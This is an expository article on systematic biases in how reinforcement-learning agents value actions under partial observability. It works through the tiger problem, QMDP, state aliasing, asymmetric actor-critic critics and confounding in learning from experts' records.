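# Systematic errors in how an agent values its actions when it cannot see everything

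## What an action is worth to an agent with partial sight

Decision theory, game theory and reinforcement learning all study agents that choose actions by estimating their values. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then follows a given policy (a rule for choosing actions). Agents usually have to estimate these values without seeing everything that matters. A doctor sees test results but not the disease itself. An engineer must close a bridge to check it for cracks, and may still miss one.

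An agent that cannot see everything often misestimates the value of its actions. Some errors fall on both sides of the true value and cancel out over many decisions. Others consistently fall in one direction, so the agent repeatedly overrates the same kind of action. This consistent error is a bias, and it is measured against the true objective. That objective consists of the rewards, the discounting of later rewards and the set of beneficiaries that someone would use to judge the agent's actions, whether or not the agent uses them itself.

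### States, observations and beliefs

The usual model of an agent with partial sight is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) takes the model from operations research and presents it for artificial intelligence. A POMDP has a set of states that the world can be in and a set of actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* brings an expected immediate reward R(s, a) and moves the world to state *s′* with probability T(s, a, s′). ("Markov" means that these quantities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.) The agent then receives an observation *o* with probability O(s′, a, o), but never the state itself.

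Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes two reasons why an agent's sight can be partial. Several states may produce the same sensor reading, as identical doors along a corridor do. The sensor may also be noisy, as when a face-recognition camera sometimes reports the wrong person.

Either way the agent needs a memory. Spaan gives an example with two states that look identical. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of 1, while the other action leaves the state unchanged and gives −1. The two actions swap roles between the states. Suppose each reward counts nine tenths as much as it would have one step earlier. An agent that sees the state earns 10 in total. An agent with a fixed response to each observation must repeat the same action forever, and gets −8 at best. Choosing by coin toss at each step raises the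 expected total to 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two, and earns at least 8.

Everything the agent has done and observed so far is its history. Histories grow without limit, so most methods compress them into a belief: the probability the agent gives to each possible state, given its history. After action *a* and observation *o*, Bayes' rule turns the old belief *b* into a new one:

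$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum uses the old belief to compute the probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that made the observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. The robot starts with equal probability in cells 1, 2 and 4 and tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If the end of the row blocks a move, the robot stays where it is. After the first move, it does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 10% on cell 1 and 45% each on cells 2 and 4. After another eastward move with no goal in sight, about 74% of the belief is on cell 4. The robot learns a good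 deal about its position from two identical observations because it knows which way it tried to move.

The agent needs to keep only a correctly computed belief. The rest of its history adds no information about the current state, so an action has the same value after any two histories that lead to the same belief.

### Action values and the Bellman equation

To value an action, the agent averages over the states it may be in and then over what it may observe next. Write *h* for the history, *b_h* for the belief that goes with it, and γ for the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. If the agent acts as well as it can afterwards, action *a* is worth

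$$Q(h,a) = \sum_s b_h(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid h,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(hao,a')$$

This is the Bellman equation, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the situation that follows. Here *hao* is the old history with the new action and observation added. The equation holds because a POMDP becomes an ordinary decision process with nothing hidden when histories are treated as its states, as Silver and Veness prove in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. Nothing is hidden in this process because the agent always knows its own history, even though it cannot see the state of the world.

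The equation applies to information-gathering actions in the same way as to any others. An action that has a negative immediate reward and leaves the state unchanged can still have the highest value, because the observation it brings improves the later choice inside the "max".

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that discounting by γ gives the same expected total reward as not discounting in a world that stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, so γ can also be read as the probability that the world continues.

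### Two doors and a tiger

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has become standard. An agent stands before two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a reward, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and hears a growl from the tiger's door with probability 0.85 and from the other door with probability 0.15. In the original, the game continues after each opening with the tiger placed at random again, and later rewards count for less. In a simpler variant, the game ends when a door opens, and the discount factor γ is 1.

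Each growl from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or 17/3, and each growl from the right divides them by the same number. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, which is the number of growls from one door minus the number from the other. At a lead of one, the odds that the tiger is behind the noisier door are 17 to 3. They rise to 289 to 9 at a lead of two and 4,913 to 27 at a lead of three.

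If *p* is the probability that the tiger is behind the noisier door, then opening the quieter one is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), which is 110p − 100. At even odds this value is −45, and the first growl raises it only to −6.5.

| Lead | Probability that the tiger is behind the noisier door | Value of opening the quieter door | Value of listening again, then playing as well as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
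| 0 | 50% | −45 | 5.16 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 6.16 |
| 2 | 96.98% | 6.68 | 7.84 |
| 3 | 99.45% | 9.40 | 8.58 |

The last column takes more work. At a lead of three the agent should open: certainty would be worth 10, so further listening could add at most 0.60 to the 9.40 already on offer, and each growl costs 1. That fixes the value of a lead of three at 9.40, and the rest follows backwards from it. At a lead of one, the next growl comes from the same door with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. At a lead of two the same sum, with 0.9698 for the belief, gives 0.829. Writing V₀, V₁ and V₂ for the values of listening at each lead, the Bellman equation becomes

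V₀ = −1 + V₁

V₁ = −1 + 0.745 V₂ + 0.255 V₀

V₂ = −1 + 0.829 × 9.40 + 0.171 V₁

The solution is V₂ = 7.84, V₁ = 6.16 and V₀ = 5.16. Listening has a higher value than opening at every lead below three, even at a lead of two, where opening already has a positive value. The best policy is therefore to listen until one door is three growls ahead and then open the other. The value of this policy at the start is 5.16.

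We can check this value by counting growls. Each growl moves the lead towards the tiger's door by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average. When the lead reaches three, it is towards the tiger's door with probability 0.9945 and towards the other door with probability 0.0055, so the average final lead towards the tiger's door is 3 × 0.989 = 2.967. Reaching a lead of three therefore takes 2.967/0.7 = 4.24 growls on average. Subtracting one point per growl from the average reward of 9.40 for opening a door gives 5.16 again. By the same method, the value at the start is −7.50 for opening at a lead of one, 3.99 at two, and 4.19 at four.

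Kaelbling and colleagues' own solution opens at a lead of two. The difference arises because a new round follows every opening in their version, so waiting for another growl also delays the next round, and the agent's goal is closer to maximizing reward per step. Leaving discounting aside, stopping at two earns 3.99 over an average of 3.68 steps, or 1.08 per step, while stopping at three earns only 0.98 per step. But when they cut the accuracy of the growls from 85% to 65%, the lead the agent needs rose to five.

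### Missing information, noise and bias

At a lead of three, the agent opens the quieter door and expects a reward of 9.40. Out of 10,000 such openings, about 9,945 give a reward of 10 and the other 55 give −100. The estimate is wrong every time, usually 0.60 too low and occasionally 109.40 too high, but the errors average to zero.

Kaelbling and colleagues note that if an agent computes its belief from a correct model of the world, the belief matches the true probabilities of the states, and the reward the agent expects is the true expected reward. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value is also not disappointed on average, provided it forms its estimates by Bayesian methods. Smith and Winkler (2006) recommend such methods for this reason in *The optimizer's curse*. Partial sight on its own therefore does not bias an agent's estimates, even if the agent knows very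 little.

An agent with an incorrect model can be biased, though. Suppose the agent takes its hearing to be 95% accurate when it is 85% accurate. At a lead of two, it puts the probability of the tiger being behind the noisier door at 99.7% and values opening the other door at 9.70. The correct value is 6.68. The agent overestimates the value by 3.02 every time it reaches a lead of two, so the error is a bias. It also opens the door immediately, when continuing to listen would have been worth 7.84. It has heard the same growls as the agent with the correct model, so missing information cannot explain the loss.

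Noise is a different kind of error, and it can lead an agent to act badly even when its estimates are right on average. Suppose an agent has the correct belief but cannot calculate the exact value of opening the door at a lead of two, so it simulates ten openings and averages the results. In about 74% of cases, the tiger appears in none of the ten and the estimate is 10. Otherwise, the estimate is −1 or lower. Over many attempts the estimates average 6.68, the true value, so they are unbiased. But an agent that correctly values listening at 7.84 will still open the door too early in about 74% of cases.

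An agent that could see through the doors would collect 10 at once, while the best policy without that ability is worth 5.16. The difference of 4.84 is due to not seeing, and no amount of careful reasoning recovers it. Some writers still count it as a loss. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, define the regret of a policy as the gap between its value and the value available to an agent that knows the state. They study how fast a gambler can find the better of two coins, and the definition works well there because a good gambler learns more about the coins as play goes on.

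It is a poor yardstick for finding errors of judgement. By that definition the best possible tiger player has a regret of 4.84, and the player who overrates its hearing has one of 6.01, and nothing in the second number separates the 1.17 it threw away from the 4.84 it never had. The better comparison is with the best value attainable on the same information. Regret then means the value lost by taking the chosen action in place of the best one open to an agent that knows as much, and the best tiger player has none. (The all-seeing value also has a use as a quick approximation, for planners willing to pretend that hidden facts will soon come out.)

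### How large an error must be to change the choice

An agent picks the action with the highest estimate, so only the order of the estimates affects its choice. Adding 50 to every estimate leaves that order unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) makes this point about learning programs that overrate their actions. Overestimates should not make the resulting policy worse if they are uniform, but they can if they are uneven.

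However, the shift has to apply to every option, and an error that sounds uniform may not do so. Suppose an agent playing the tiger game overestimates the value of everything still to come by 2 but values opening a door correctly. This raises its value for listening but not for opening, because opening ends the game. At a lead of three, it values listening at 10.58 and opening at 9.40, so it listens when it should open.

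When the errors are uneven, their size still limits the damage. Suppose every estimate Q̂ lies within *e* of the correct value Q. Let *a\** be the best action and *a* the one the agent picks. The agent picked *a*, so its estimate for *a* was at least as high as its estimate for *a\**. Then

Q(a) ≥ Q̂(a) − e ≥ Q̂(a\*) − e ≥ Q(a\*) − 2e

and the mistake costs at most 2e. The worst case arises when the agent overrates the action it picks by the full *e* and underrates the best one by as much.

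If every estimate is within e of the true value, the agent will choose the best action whenever that action is worth more than the runner-up by over 2e. In the tiger problem, the gap between listening and opening is 50.16 at the start, so an agent whose estimates are off by 25 still listens first. The gap falls to 1.17 at a lead of two and 0.82 at a lead of three, so an agent that keeps every error below 0.4 plays perfectly.

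The limit of 2e applies to a single decision, but an agent makes many. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if all action values are within *e* of the correct ones, an agent that always takes the highest estimate loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. They interpret this as losing about twice the estimation error at each step. If γ is 0.95, the total loss can reach 40e.

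With no discounting, the formula sets no limit, and the tiger problem shows that this is a real danger. An agent that overrates listening by 0.6 and underrates opening by 0.6 at every lead never opens a door. At a lead of three, it values listening at 9.18 and opening at 8.80, so it listens. At higher leads, the correct values differ by 1, less than its combined error of 1.2, so it keeps listening. Each decision loses at most 1 point, which is within what the 2e argument allows, but the agent repeats the decision forever.

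Singh and Yee warn that if the whole task is to reach some goal and the discount factor is low, a policy that never reaches the goal can have a discounted total almost as high as one that goes straight there. A small loss in the discounted total can therefore mean complete failure at the task.

### When the agent never sees the reward

So far the agent has known the penalty for encountering a tiger, but sometimes an agent cannot observe the objective itself. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa, though she will probably never see the result.

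One response is to replace the reward the agent cannot perceive with its expected value given everything the agent has observed. Kosoy shows that this substitution leaves the expected total reward of every policy unchanged. The tiger values above also average over states and never use a payment the agent has received. If the reward of 10 went to a stranger and the agent never heard what was behind the door, opening at a lead of three would still be worth 9.40. A hidden reward therefore causes no bias in an agent whose model is already correct.

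An agent that cannot see everything may never get a correct model. Kosoy constructs a case with two hypotheses that predict exactly the same observations but call for opposite actions, so the agent can never learn which is true. The tiger problem, in which an agent listens for growls to work out which of two doors hides a tiger, has a version of this. Suppose the agent does not know whether growls usually come from the tiger's door or, because of an echo, from the other one. Over many rounds, it can learn from the growls alone that about 85% of them in a round come from the same door. But it can learn whether that door hides the tiger only by finding out what happened when it opened one, which it can never do if the payoffs stay hidden.

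Kosoy's remedy is to restrict the objective to differences that some experiment could reveal. For every such reward, some test gives an unbiased estimate, though the test may take a lot of resources. For example, a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight can see which balls are gold and which are silver, but it still has to weigh some to learn which metal is heavier.

Monitored decision processes model the penalty for such tests directly. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) contrasts these processes, in which the reward may be hidden, with POMDPs, in which the state may be hidden. An example in *Beyond Optimism* (2024) has a button that switches monitoring on and off. The agent sees rewards from its environment only when monitoring is on, and it then also receives a penalty. An agent that does not know the rewards has to push the button before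 it can learn the best policy, even though pushing it is a poor action for an agent that already knows them. Some rewards may stay unobservable whatever the agent does. For that case, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) replaces the usual notion of an optimal policy with a minimax one, which guards against the worst case.

### Five sources of bias

The closed door alone does not bias an agent's estimates if its model and arithmetic are correct, so a biased estimate must have another cause. Five such causes have large literatures. Information may be unequal, so that somebody else knows where the tiger is and the agent misjudges what that person's advice, offers or behaviour reveals. The agent may discount the future more steeply than the true objective does, or by a rule that makes it reverse its own plans. It may have a cognitive bias that distorts either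 its beliefs, as with the player who trusts its hearing too much, or the weight it puts on gains and losses. It may fail to coordinate with other agents because it guesses wrongly what they will do or ignores how its action affects them. Finally, when there are too many possible futures to consider, the agent has to sample a few, and both how it samples them and how it chooses among the resulting estimates can introduce bias.

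## Assuming that hidden facts will soon be known, or never will

An agent with a correct model and a correct belief can still misjudge its actions if it values them as though it will later see more, or less, than it really will. The agent imagined in the calculation then has different information from the agent that has to act. Planners use this approximation to save computation, because an exact calculation has to follow every observation the agent might receive at every step, and the number of possible histories soon becomes too large to handle.

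### Averaging the values of an all-seeing agent

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a shortcut that goes by the name QMDP. It first solves the problem as though the agent could see the state, which is far easier, and obtains a value Q_MDP(s, a) for every action in every state. It then averages these values over the agent's belief *b*:

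$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

The average accounts for the agent's current uncertainty about the state, but each Q_MDP(s, a) is calculated as if the agent will see the state from the next step onwards. QMDP therefore gives the value of acting once without knowing the state and then seeing it at every later step.

In the tiger problem, an agent that can see through the doors but listens first loses 1 and then gains 10, wherever the tiger is. QMDP therefore values listening at 9 at every lead. The correct value rises from 5.16 at the start to 8.58 at a lead of three, so the overestimate shrinks from 3.84 to 0.42 as the agent becomes more certain. QMDP values opening a door correctly because the game then ends, leaving no later choice that extra knowledge could improve.

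Despite these errors, QMDP plays perfectly here. It values listening at 9. Opening the quieter door is worth 6.68 at a lead of two and 9.40 at a lead of three, so QMDP first opens at a lead of three, as the best policy does.

The error can only be an overestimate. Compare an agent that learns the state before it chooses with one that has to choose first:

$$\sum_s b(s)\,\max_a Q(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

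The left side averages the value of the best action in each state, while the right side is the highest average value that a single action can achieve. In each state, the best action is worth at least as much as any action fixed in advance, so the left side can't be smaller. If an agent has to open a door at the start of the tiger game, the left side is 10 and the right side is −45.

QMDP is exact when only one action remains, because no later choice follows. With two actions remaining, it values the second choice by taking the value of the best action in each possible state and averaging those values. But the agent will have to choose a single action under its next belief, so it can get only the highest average value that any one action offers. Each further step adds another error of this kind, and these errors all raise the estimate. With more than one action remaining, QMDP is exact only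 if the agent will know enough at each later step to pick the action that is best in the true state.

### An action that reveals nothing

Suppose the agent can also wait, for a reward of −0.5. Waiting changes nothing and produces no growl. The correct value of waiting at the start is 4.66, which is 0.5 less than that of listening, because the agent receives −0.5 and then faces the same game, worth 5.16.

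QMDP values waiting at 9.5 and listening at 9, because it assumes that the agent will see the tiger after either one. The agent therefore waits. Waiting produces no growl, so the belief stays the same and the agent waits again. It waits forever, losing half a point each time. Even an agent that starts with a lead of three will do this, because opening is worth only 9.40.

QMDP overestimates the value of waiting by 4.84 and of listening by 3.84. The difference of 1 is the value of hearing a first growl, which raises the value of the game from 5.16 to 6.16. QMDP leaves this gain out because it assumes that the agent will have full knowledge after any action. The immediate reward for listening is only 0.5 lower than for waiting, so the omission makes QMDP rank waiting above listening, although listening is better.

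One remedy is to plan several steps ahead with correct beliefs and use QMDP only for the steps after that. In the game with waiting, the agent has to plan eight steps this way before it prefers to listen. Tan and Xu measured how the error falls with planning depth in other problems. Planners that sample possible worlds and solve each one separately also assume that the agent will soon know which world it is in.

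### Planning without future observations

A planner can make the opposite assumption and choose a whole sequence of actions in advance, ignoring anything the agent might observe. In the tiger problem, such a plan can't use a growl to choose the door. Listening and then opening a door picked in advance is worth −1 − 45 = −46, while opening at once is worth −45. The planner therefore opens at once, which is worth 50.16 less than following the best policy.

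This method never overestimates. An agent that receives observations can ignore them and follow the fixed sequence, so the true value is at least that of the sequence. The true value therefore lies between the two approximations.

| First action | Ignoring future observations | Correct value | QMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open either door | −45 | −45 | −45 |
| Listen | −46 | 5.16 | 9 |
| Wait | −45.5 | 4.66 | 9.5 |

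Both approximations rank waiting above listening, and so does any weighted average of them. One assumes full knowledge and the other assumes none, but in both the agent's actions don't affect what it will know, so neither can give an action a higher value for what it reveals. Having an upper and a lower limit on each value therefore doesn't help the agent decide whether to listen.

### One observation for several states

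An agent can also lose information it has already received if it treats an observation as the state when several states produce that same observation. Researchers call this state aliasing, and one example is Spaan's pair of identical-looking states. An agent may need its entire history to act as well as possible, as Baisero and Amato note in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2022), citing 1994 work by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan.

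In the tiger problem, a player that reacts only to the latest growl can't track how many more growls have come from one door than the other. The best it can do is open a door after the first growl, for an expected total reward of −7.50, compared with 5.16 for a player that keeps count.

Aliasing can also bias the values that an agent learns, even when the latest observation is all it needs to choose well. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) show this with a different tiger problem in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*. There are two labeled doors, with a treasure behind the left one and a tiger behind the right. The agent can enter the room in front of it or swap to the other door. Once inside a room, it stays there forever in the dark, and the treasure room gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent is equally likely to start at either door or in either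 room.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a policy of always entering, standing at the left door is worth 9 and standing at the right door is worth 0. Inside, the treasure room is worth 10 and the tiger room 0, but both look dark, so the agent learns an average value of 5 for "dark". It uses temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next observation. Both doors lead to "dark", so the agent learns a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for each.

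This error would make the agent choose wrongly at the tiger's door. It would value entering at 4.5 and swapping at 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, so it would enter, even though swapping is really worth 8.1. The label on the door was enough for the right decision, but the learning rule mixed the two rooms together. An agent that waited to see the total following each observation would have learned the correct values, 9 and 0.

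According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Q-learning, a standard temporal-difference method, does poorly in partially observable problems because it makes the strong assumption that the latest observation is a Markov state. The paper adds that policies without memory can still do fairly well in many such problems.

*Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning* (Barfuss and Mann, 2021) derives what these learners converge towards on average. For each observation, the learner averages the rewards of the hidden states that could produce it, weighted by how often its behaviour leads to each state. Its estimates can therefore change when its policy changes, even if the world stays the same.

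Partial sight sometimes helped the learners. In a task about harvesting a renewable resource, a learner with partial sight could reach a better outcome faster, and in some social dilemmas partial sight helped agents cooperate. In other cases it trapped learning in harmful cycles. A bias in the estimates can thus offset some other fault in how the agents learn, but it may not.

### Training a critic on the hidden state

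Many agents learn in a simulator before working in the real world. The simulator tracks the full state, so designers can use that state in training even though the finished agent will never see it.

Actor-critic methods make this easy. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second program that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic is needed only during training, so it can take the state as input while the actor gets only the history. This is called an asymmetric actor-critic. Lambrechts and colleagues credit asymmetric learning with helping recent systems that race drones and control fusion plasmas.

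The actor learns by adjusting its parameters θ along the gradient of its expected total reward *J*:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, Q(h_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t; h_t)\right]$$

Here π(a; h) is the probability that the actor takes action *a* after history *h*. The formula makes actions with high values more likely. In practice, the temporal-difference error replaces Q. This error is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus the value of the present one. The action becomes more likely if the error is positive and less likely if it is negative.

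The formula requires the values of histories. A common variant instead uses a critic that estimates V(s), the value of a state. Baisero and Amato prove two results that show problems with this variant.

The first result is that V(s) generally has no definite meaning. The value of a state depends on what the agent will do there, and the agent decides from its history. To find the probability of each action in state *s*, we would have to average over all the histories that could have led to *s*. These histories have different lengths, and we can't infer from the state how much time has passed, so the probability of a history given the state is undefined. We could supply the missing probabilities by fixing how often the agent visits each history in training, but the value would then depend on how the agent gathered its data as well as on its policy.

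The second result is that V(s) is generally biased even when it is well defined. An agent can reach the same belief through two different histories and still act differently after each. In a maze, for example, it may reach the same place by two routes and learn nothing on either. Because the agent acts differently afterwards, the two histories can have different values. But averaging V(s) over the same belief gives the same number for both, so the average is wrong for at least one of them.

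Adding the time step to the state would give the value a definite meaning, but the tiger problem shows that it would not remove the bias, a question Baisero and Amato leave open. After four growls, the lead can be zero or two. These situations have different values, but a critic given only the tiger's position and the time must assign them the same value.

They also give a numerical example. The state is good or bad with equal probability and never changes. The good state always produces the observation "good", and the bad state produces "good" or "bad" at random. The agent can take an action called "good", which gives a reward of 1 in either state, or one called "bad", which gives no reward. Its policy is to take the action with the same name as the latest observation. With a discount factor of γ, the good state is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the bad state is worth half as much.

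After a first observation of "good", the state is good with probability 2/3. The average of the state values is then

$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)} = \frac{5}{6(1-\gamma)}$$

But the agent is about to copy "good" and is certain to receive 1 now. Only from the next step does its expected reward fall to 5/6. The correct value is

$$1 + \gamma\,\frac{5}{6(1-\gamma)} = \frac{6-\gamma}{6(1-\gamma)}$$

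The state critic's value is too low by 1/6 for any γ. (The last line of the published derivation has 60 in the denominator, but the arithmetic gives 6.) With γ at 0.9, the critic gives 8.33 instead of the correct 8.50. It has averaged over observations that the agent might have received in the bad state, although the agent has already received "good".

This bias would not change the agent's choice, because neither action affects the state and the error is the same for both, but in the tiger problem it does. Suppose the actor plays the best policy, which opens a door at a lead of three. The tiger doesn't move while the agent listens, so a state critic assigns the same value before and after a growl. Temporal-difference learning brings this value to 5.16, the average total for a whole game.

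Listening then always has an error of −1 + 5.16 − 5.16 = −1, as if it achieved nothing. At a lead of two, opening has an average error of 6.68 − 5.16 = 1.52. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to open at two, which lowers its expected total from 5.16 towards 3.99. With correct history values, the average error at a lead of two would be 0 for listening and −1.17 for opening, and training would not change the policy. An actor that initially opens a door at once does even worse. Its critic settles at −45, which gives opening an average error of 0 and listening an error of −1, so the actor never learns to listen.

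The error comes from adding the value of the next state. Subtracting the value of the present state does not cause it, because the agent chooses its action without seeing that state, so the subtraction favours no action on average.

A state critic can be unbiased if each observation corresponds to exactly one state and the policy uses only the latest observation. Baisero and Amato point out that the robot tasks in an early and influential study by Pinto and colleagues were of this kind, because every camera image showed nearly the whole workspace. Success in such tasks is weak evidence about problems where the agent must search for information.

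### Giving the critic the history as well

The remedy that Baisero and Amato propose is a critic that takes both the history and the state. The history determines how the agent will behave and the state determines how the world will respond, so V(h, s) has a definite meaning. Averaging it over the belief gives exactly the history value:

$$V(h) = \sum_s b_h(s)\,V(h,s)$$

At a lead of two in the tiger problem, the best policy is worth 8.56 if the tiger is behind the noisier door and −15.04 if it is behind the quieter one. The agent's belief gives these cases probabilities of 96.98% and 3.02%, so their weighted average is the correct value, 7.84. Each training example uses only one of the two numbers, so the estimates are noisy but correct on average. The noise falls as the agent becomes more certain of the state.

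The history value is already the right quantity for training, so it's less obvious why the state should help at all. Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state acts as a hint. A critic with only the history has to learn how to summarize a long sequence of observations, and the state roughly indicates what the summary should contain. If they are right, a state drawn at random from the agent's belief would help as much as the true one.

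They compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 training runs for each setting. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, a corridor forks towards two exits, and the agent can find out which one is heaven only by visiting a priest elsewhere. Only the critic that sees both the state and the history led to a solution. The state critic failed, and so did the ordinary critic, which sees only the history, even though it has no bias of this kind.

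The state critic also failed in two memory tasks, converged slowly to worse policies in two shopping tasks, and collapsed during training in a cleaning task. It was competitive only in Car-Flag. The critic with both inputs did best in the shopping tasks and matched the better of the other two critics in the remaining four.

Baisero and Amato also looked at the critics' estimates at the fork in the larger Heaven-Hell task. For a given position of heaven, the state critic gave the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest. The critic with both inputs gave a higher value after the visit, and so gave the agent a reason to make it. The state critic gave no credit for learning where heaven was, the same kind of error it would make in the tiger problem.

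### When the extra information helps

The hidden state may not speed up learning, even if the average is correct. Lambrechts and colleagues study its effect on learning for agents with limited memory, such as those that keep only their last few observations. They derive upper limits on how far the critic's estimates can be from the correct values after a given amount of training. For an ordinary critic, the limit includes an aliasing term that grows with the difference between the belief based on the full history and the belief based on what the agent remembers. The limit for a critic that sees both the state and the agent's memory has no such term.

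Their dark-room example shows why. With the state as an input, the critic can learn values of 10 for the treasure room and 0 for the tiger room, which give the doors their correct values of 9 and 0. The state alone caused bias in the tiger problem, but here the critic also has the agent's memory, so adding the state removes bias.

However, the actor has to fit estimates that vary with a state it can't see, and Lambrechts and colleagues note that this can leave a larger error in the policy gradient. Their analysis also assumes a fixed rule for updating the memory and a critic that is linear in its inputs. It compares upper limits on the error, so a smaller upper limit for one method doesn't prove that it will have the smaller error in a particular problem.

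The critic does not need to see the whole state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proves that giving the critic any signal that depends on the state leaves the policy gradient unbiased, provided that the critic also has the history. The paper proposes two tests for choosing a signal. The first, run before training, checks whether the signal is related to the part of future reward that the history fails to predict. The second checks whether a critic makes better predictions with the signal than without it.

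They tried the tests on an artificial problem whose state had five features. The agent saw the first two, and the reward depended almost entirely on the last two. Both tests favoured signals that included the last two. Total reward over training was about 123,000 when the critic received every feature except the irrelevant third, 119,000 when it received the full state, and 106,000 when it received no extra information. The standard deviations across ten runs were 16,000 to 18,000, so the results give some support for using the extra information but don't show that the partial signal is better than the full state.

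Ebi and colleagues also ran twelve standard tasks. Their partial signals did better than the full state in some, including Car-Flag, and slightly worse in the smaller Heaven-Hell task. In Repeat First, the critic with no extra information did best. For half of the tasks, they show only the best of several partial signals, which biases the comparison in favour of partial signals.

Giving the critic the full history usually means training a second network to summarize it. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* that the critic can reuse the actor's memory instead. The actor's choices depend on the history only through that memory, and the state determines how the world responds. The memory and the state therefore predict future rewards as well as the full history and the state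 do, even if the memory has lost much of the history.

The experiment used simulated drones. A pursuer with a small onboard camera had ten seconds to come within 20 centimetres of an evader, in an open arena or in one with a wall that could hide the evader. Over 20 runs per setting, the critic with the actor's memory did at least as well as the one with its own summary of the history, and learned faster.

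However, the biased critic that saw only the state did just as well in the open arena and only marginally worse with the wall. Louette and colleagues attribute this to how much the pursuer could see. In the open arena, the evader was visible whenever the camera pointed at it, so the history added little to the state. Their training method may also have reduced the effect of the bias, which enters through the critic's estimates. It gives most of the weight to rewards received over many steps, while Baisero and Amato's method relies on the critic's estimate after a single step.

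Louette and colleagues also found that a critic given the state, the current image and the previous action failed in both arenas. This result is harder to explain. They take it as confirmation that the critic needs a memory, but the critic given only the state had no memory either, and its actor learned to catch the evader.

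## Learning from, trading with and judging those who know more

So far, the tiger player's only evidence has been growls. Now suppose somebody else can see through the doors. The player may study that person's past choices, trade with them, or judge how well they did. In each case the other person's actions depend on something the player can't see, and a player that gets this dependence wrong will misvalue its own actions.

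### Learning from an expert's records

An expert who can see the tiger plays many rounds. The records show which door the expert opened and the reward, but not where the tiger was. The expert opens the right-hand door only when it is safe, so the recorded reward for opening it is always 10. A player that averages these rewards will value opening the right-hand door at 10. If the player can't see the tiger and it is equally likely to be behind either door, the action is worth −45, so the estimate is 55 too high. More records don't reduce the error, because the average stays at 10.

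The error arises because the tiger's position affects both the expert's choice and the reward. Statisticians call such a hidden common cause a confounder. They write do(*a*) for an action that somebody takes without regard to the hidden state *s*, and distinguish two averages:

$$E[r \mid a] = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,R(s,a) \qquad\qquad E[r \mid do(a)] = \sum_s P(s)\,R(s,a)$$

Conditioning on the action uses P(s | a), the probability of each state given that the expert chose *a*. If the expert opened the right-hand door, the tiger must be on the left, and the average is 10. Intervening uses P(s), the probabilities that held before anyone acted, and gives −45. Conditioning is correct for a player that watches the expert open a door in the current round, but wrong for one that opens the door itself.

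*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes this error in sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. In the paper's example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the right one. A model trained on the expert's choices and their outcomes gives each box a one-half probability of being chosen. Once the expert has chosen, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty. But if the model makes the choice, it picks a box at random, adds that choice to the sequence and again predicts a prize with certainty, because it treats its own action as evidence of where the prize is.

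The error can grow when the choice repeats. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. A model that conditions on its own pulls therefore multiplies the odds that an arm is the best, rather than any given other arm, by 6 each time it pulls that arm. A pull that pays nothing should cut those odds to a third, but combined with the factor of 6 it doubles them, so the model grows more confident in an arm each time it pulls it and gets nothing.

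The remedy is to leave the probability of the model's own action out of the update. If θ is the hidden fact, such as which arm is best, and *o* is the outcome, the two updates are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a) \qquad\qquad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

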